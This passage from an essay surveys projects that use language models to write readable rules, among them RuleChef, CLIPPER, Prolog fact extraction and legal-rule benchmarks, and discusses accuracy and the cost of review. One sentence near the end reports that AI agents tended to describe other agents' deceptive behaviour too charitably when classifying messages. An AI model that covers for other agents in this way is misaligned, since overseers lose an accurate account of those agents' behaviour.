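Another commenter asked for an interesting task, such as paraphrasing or judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, on which an expert system would be more robust than a fairly small neural network trained on GPT-4's answers. The commenter doubted that there were any, because hard tasks have many edge cases that would break the expert system. The commenter thought readable rules would help people understand a failure afterwards, but a collection of ad hoc rules would not fail less often. The commenter also asked whether Skalse knew how to write rules that don't interact strangely.

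Skalse had no examples to offer. He thought the main problem with symbolic programs was the labour they required, and cited Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which took a large team four years to build. A fleet of language models might do the equivalent of 1,000 years of work over a weekend. That would address the labour problem but not the problem of interactions between rules, since 1,000 years of rule-writing could produce a very large number of interactions.

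Caspar Oesterheld suggested a compromise. For chess, language models could write 1,000 small functions that each detect one feature of a position, such as whether White still has both bishops. A neural network would evaluate the position from these features, and could probably be smaller than a network that had to do everything. Skalse agreed that some unreadable parts would probably be necessary. He would also accept rules of the form "do X, because on average this works well", as long as people could understand X. The asthma rule met that condition and was still dangerous. Oesterheld replied that it also seemed to matter whether a person could see why a rule might be useful.

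### What models have written since

Some projects have used language models to collect facts. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025) describes software that asks a language model about a topic, such as Plato, then about each related concept in its answer, and so on. The software stores the answers in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The researchers ran it on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, which produced nearly 300 lines per topic. They then checked ten random lines from each topic against reference works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 248 of the 250 right and GPT-4.1 got 249.

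A second check compared the facts with the public database Wikidata. At first, the search often found the wrong entry, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. After the researchers corrected these matches by hand, 60 of the 62 facts they could check were right. These are good results, but they cover famous topics, on which models are usually accurate. The researchers also confirmed that their Prolog programs ran, but did not test whether any of them could give good advice about a case.

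Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, set a harder task, which was to find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights so that somebody could remove it. A language model wrote the rules as search patterns. One of them looks for "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, which is the usual form of a case number. RuleChef shows the model examples of what its rules got wrong and asks for changes. It then tries the changes on passages the model has not seen, and rejects them if the results get worse. The researchers measured how much each step helped:

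| How the model wrote the rules | Score on dates, numbers and codes | Score on people, places and similar items | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| With repeated corrections | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With repeated corrections, each tested on unseen passages | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |

(The score, out of 100, combines how many of the right items the rules found with how many of the items they marked were right.)

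The model's first rules looked plausible but were nearly useless for names. When it revised its rules without a test, those for dates and numbers got worse, because it wrote patterns that fitted the particular mistakes it had seen.

On 127 complete judgments, a set of 22 rules found 72% of the personal information and 83% of the items that identified somebody directly. Longformer, a neural network that other researchers had trained for this task, found 92% of the personal information and raised fewer false alarms. This supports the commenter who expected edge cases to defeat rules. But in a separate test on short passages, the rules did better on dates, numbers and codes than the other systems, one of which was the same language model asked to find the information directly. The model took about 12 minutes to write the rules.

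Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, started from SLIPPER, a rule-learning program of 1999, and replaced its statistical search with a language model. Their program, CLIPPER, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer will leave a phone company. In each round, it shows the model up to 100 examples, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly, and asks for one new rule. It then measures the rule on all the training data and gives it the weight

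½ ln(p/q),

where p is the share of the data made up of "yes" cases that the rule covers, q is the same for "no" cases, and hard examples count for more. (A small correction avoids division by zero.) A rule that covers 20% on the "yes" side and 5% on the "no" side gets ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. For a new customer, the program starts from a default value that favours "no", adds the weights of all the rules that apply, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.

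Averaged over seven tasks, CLIPPER was wrong on 22.5% of new cases after training on 1,200 examples, and SLIPPER was wrong on 23.4% when limited to the same number. CLIPPER typically needed 5 to 14 rules. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text, including the commenter's example of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. But it was compared with other methods that produce readable models, so the results do not show whether its rules would match a trained network.

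CLIPPER's errors tended to increase when the researchers replaced meaningful names in the data with arbitrary ones. The language model had evidently been using background knowledge of the subject to write better rules. The finished rules run without the language model, so the program has none of this knowledge when it classifies a new case. Lenat criticized expert systems for the same lack of background knowledge.

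People also write rules with a model's help for the reason Skalse gave. Kumar and colleagues mention that, while investigating a hacking incident, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with AI agents on simple search patterns for classifying messages. The agents could have classified the messages directly, but METR had found that they tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

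### The old difficulties

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck has eased most where the knowledge is already in writing. King proposes building new expert systems from the scientific literature. In his plan, a language model finds the relevant papers, picks out each claim with its conditions, and translates it into a formal language with standard terms. Other software checks the claims for consistency, links them to their evidence, and tests what the claims imply. People or experiments settle what remains unresolved, and only verified claims enter the knowledge base.

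The links to evidence would supply some of the reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN. But King goes too far when he concludes that "certified scientific knowledge can now be generated at scale". If a model misreads a paper and the resulting claim contradicts nothing else, no step in the plan is certain to catch it. The plan could also miss a claim copied accurately from a mistaken source, such as the old account of low glucose in meningitis.

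King acknowledges that models still have trouble with complex tables, figures and conditions that a paper leaves implicit. Recent trials found similar problems. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, found that most leading models extracted data well from papers they were given, but could struggle with scientific context. When AI agents had to find the papers themselves, they missed some and invented others. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) describes software that processes hundreds of articles in a few hours. Formal definitions helped it flag implausible values, but combining information from different paragraphs of an article remained difficult.

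Knowledge that nobody has written down still has to come from people. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that experts writing alone skip steps that seem obvious to them, and that an interviewer can bring these out. They compared 20 explanations that an expert gave in an interview with 20 that the same expert wrote alone, all of decisions about fiction. Three language models rated the interview explanations far higher for natural reasoning (4.8 against 1.3), but the written ones higher for density of information. Zou and Xu were the interviewer and the expert, and natural reasoning is not necessarily correct, so this is only a hint that interviews like those of the 1980s are still needed.

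Unstated limits remain a problem. If none of CLIPPER's rules applies to a customer, the program gives its default answer of "no", which looks the same as a well-supported "no". A version that extracts values from text gives no answer when no rule matches, which is safer. Language models might also list the ways a rule could fail, as Lenat wanted Cyc to do, though none of these experiments tested that. For example, a model trained on text about marsh plants could flag the papyrus for the nursery.

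Rules still interact in these systems, though in different ways than before. When two of RuleChef's rules disagree, it uses the one with the higher priority or, if they tie, the one that was right more often on unseen passages. It discounts small samples, so a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 does not outrank one that was right 95 times out of 100. This is a sensible form of conflict resolution, but a reader needs the test results as well as the rules to predict which rule RuleChef will use. In CLIPPER, each rule's weight depends on which cases the earlier rules handled badly. If someone deletes an early rule, the later weights no longer fit, so Davis and King would not have called the program highly modular. With a dozen rules, a person can run CLIPPER again, but nobody in these studies maintained thousands of rules that change every year, as DEC did.

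The experiments were also too short to show what happens when inputs change. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which has a model write Python rules for judging startup founders, lists as an advantage that a rule always gives the same output for the same input. The amiodarone alert had the same consistency, even after its drug code was out of date. A language model could have corrected that rule in seconds, but only after somebody noticed the problem. RuleChef can update existing rules from new examples and comments, so repairs should be cheap, but there are no figures yet for the cost of maintaining such rules over years.

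The asthma rule would probably have passed RuleChef's test on unseen cases or earned a good weight in CLIPPER. The law offers a more exact standard of correctness in some areas. *DeonticBench* (2026) uses language models to translate statutes into Prolog and apply them to particular cases. It kept only programs that ran without errors and gave the known right answer. A program can still reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and human experts checked only a random subset of an early batch.

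### More rules than anyone can read

Checking a sample takes little work and shows roughly how many statements are wrong, but not which ones. According to Garrido-Merchán and Puente, their method could produce about 750,000 statements on one topic in 30 hours for $325. If one in 250 is wrong, as in their sample from GPT-4.1, there would be about 3,000 errors. A person checking one statement a minute would need about six working years to find them. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) deals with biomedical knowledge from 20 million papers, and spending a minute on each paper would take more than 160 working years.

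Other language models could do some of the reviewing. Romanov and colleagues suggest having models cross-check repeated extractions so that researchers need to settle only the disputed cases. This saves work, but if the models all make the same mistake, they will agree and nobody will check the result. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) also reports that models generally predict a program's output less accurately the more decisions the program makes as it runs, and a large set of rules involves many decisions. If people leave the review to models, they are again trusting systems they cannot read, which is what Skalse wanted to avoid.

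A program can stay small even when its rules take little effort to write. Kumar and colleagues contrast CLIPPER with FeatLLM, an earlier system that in most of its experiments wrote 200 rules for each possible answer from at most 64 examples. CLIPPER averaged fewer than ten rules from 2,000 examples. RuleChef drops any rule whose removal does no harm, and one run ended with nine rules that found people and places better than the larger sets in the table. A specialist could read nine rules and debate each one in an afternoon, although people often miss faults even in short models.

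Some checks also work on rule sets of any size. Software can search 750,000 rules for a forbidden treatment as easily as 20, so Skalse's guarantee about homeopathy would not require anyone to read them all. Someone would still have to specify which terms, such as "arnica 30C", refer to homeopathic remedies.
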